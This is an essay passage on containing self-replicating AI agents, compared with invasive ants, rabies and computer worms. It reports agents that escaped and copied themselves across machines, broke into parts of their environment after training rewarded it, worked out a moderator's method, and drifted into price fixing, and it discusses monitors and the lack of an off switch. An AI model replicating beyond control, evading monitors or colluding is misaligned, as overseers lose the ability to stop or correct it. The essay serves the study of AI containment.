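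The comparison with biological invasions rightly suggests that a population can do great harm without malice or superior intelligence. Müller and colleagues give the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of much more intelligent animals. The comparison also suggests acting early, since both Argentine ants and OpenAI's agents were easiest to deal with before they spread.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that today's AIs are more like domestic animals than wild ones. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Farmers decide which animals breed and have favoured docile ones, and AI companies likewise decide which models to copy. Boudry and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that such selection need not produce selfish AIs, even in a ruthless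 market. Both agree that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

Müller and colleagues draw much the same distinction, between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but trust the breeders less. AI companies select for cognitive ability, which may help an AI escape, unlike the traits farmers selected for, such as milk and wool. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) adds that AIs have already copied themselves by breaking into other computers. This is true, but in the Palisade Research experiment it cites, people told the agents to do it.

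Boudry is right that companies still control the reproduction of the most capable models, but OpenAI's agents became dangerous under that control. The company started every one of them, and its own training made them dangerous by sometimes rewarding them for breaking into parts of their environment.

### Where agents are easier to control than animals

AI agents need processors, and capable models need expensive ones, whereas an ant needs only food and a place to nest. The research worm, for instance, depended on machines with a GPU. Anthropic's experiments with television boxes suggest that this constraint is weakening, though those agents ran extremely slowly. Wright (2026) adds in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'* that Anthropic did not build a fully autonomous version.

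Computers also keep records. Investigators at OpenAI could trace nearly every message they sampled to the action that had produced it, and machines infected with Conficker contacted the defenders' servers daily. The people searching for ants on Tiritiri Matangi had no such records, and for years they missed a colony at a site they checked every year. But records help only if someone reads them, understands them and has the power to act. OpenAI took more than two months to read and understand its records, and Conficker's opponents never had the power to act on theirs.

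Identical copies share their flaws. A treatment that kills 99 per cent of ant nests will almost never kill all of 1,000 nests, because each nest has its own chance of surviving. Suppose instead that 1,000 agents are exact copies, and that a treatment has a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all and otherwise stops none. Conficker is close to this second case, since one patch closed the same flaw on every machine that installed it. It still persisted, which shows that a shared flaw is useful only if people can reach all the copies.

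The same uniformity makes failures more dangerous. Anderson warns that when one copy of a model misbehaves, other copies in the same situation are likely to do the same. Companies often use AI models to monitor agents, and Anderson recommends choosing a monitor from a different model family so one flaw is less likely to affect both the agents and the monitor.

Developers can also design and test agents before releasing them. The mealybug wasp has a good record because scientists chose an insect with a narrow diet, and Singapore releases only male mosquitoes so that it can stop at any time. Software developers can go further and program an agent to delete itself on a set date, as the creator of the Welchia worm did.

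But Müller and colleagues point out that people can test a complex AI only by watching what it does, which may not reveal rare failures. If 10,000 tests produce no dangerous behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures.

### Where agents are harder to control

The most obvious difficulty in containing agents is their speed. Argentine ants spread so slowly on foot that a conservation team can spend a year raising money and still catch up with a small infestation. OpenAI's agents had posted more than 1,000 messages within three hours of opening their second board, and Palisade's agents made a chain of copies across four machines in about the same time. If people have to meet to decide on a response, the population will often have changed before they start.

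Agents can also work out how to respond to what people do. Argentine ants avoid a poisoned feeder, but they cannot study the pest controller's methods. The agents on the German wiki figured out their moderator's method, and the research worm planned a separate attack for each machine. Müller and colleagues add that evolving AIs could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, whereas organisms depend on useful mutations.

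Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, therefore says that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle". Cotra told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that agents with the same motives will be far more capable within six months and will look hard for new security gaps. Cotra argues that companies must also stop agents from wanting to cheat, and wants agreed rules that apply to all companies. But stronger sandboxes would still have prevented this attack, and preventing one attack gives a company time to correct its training.

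Unlike a breeding animal, an agent that copies itself needs no mate, and its copy needs no time to grow up and can start with everything the original knew. Because the Conficker worm spread by copying itself, a single copy could restart an infection. Air and colleagues warn that once agents replicate beyond the system that launched them, "there is no single off switch". Crawley and Tanaka propose that if agents need one another's help to gain new computers, there could still be a threshold below which the population shrinks, but nobody has measured one.

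Finally, the people who own the agents may want to keep them. Agents do work that people value, whereas hardly anyone in California is trying to protect Argentine ants. When OpenAI's security staff found the first message board, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. Criminals have a stronger motive, and someone revived the Retadup worm's servers seven years after French police cleaned it up.

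Ownership will become more complicated as agents from different companies deal with one another. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents were a single population with one owner, and expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. If agents on several platforms drifted into fixing prices, as Anthropic's did, each company could switch off its own agents, but the first to do so would lose business to the others.
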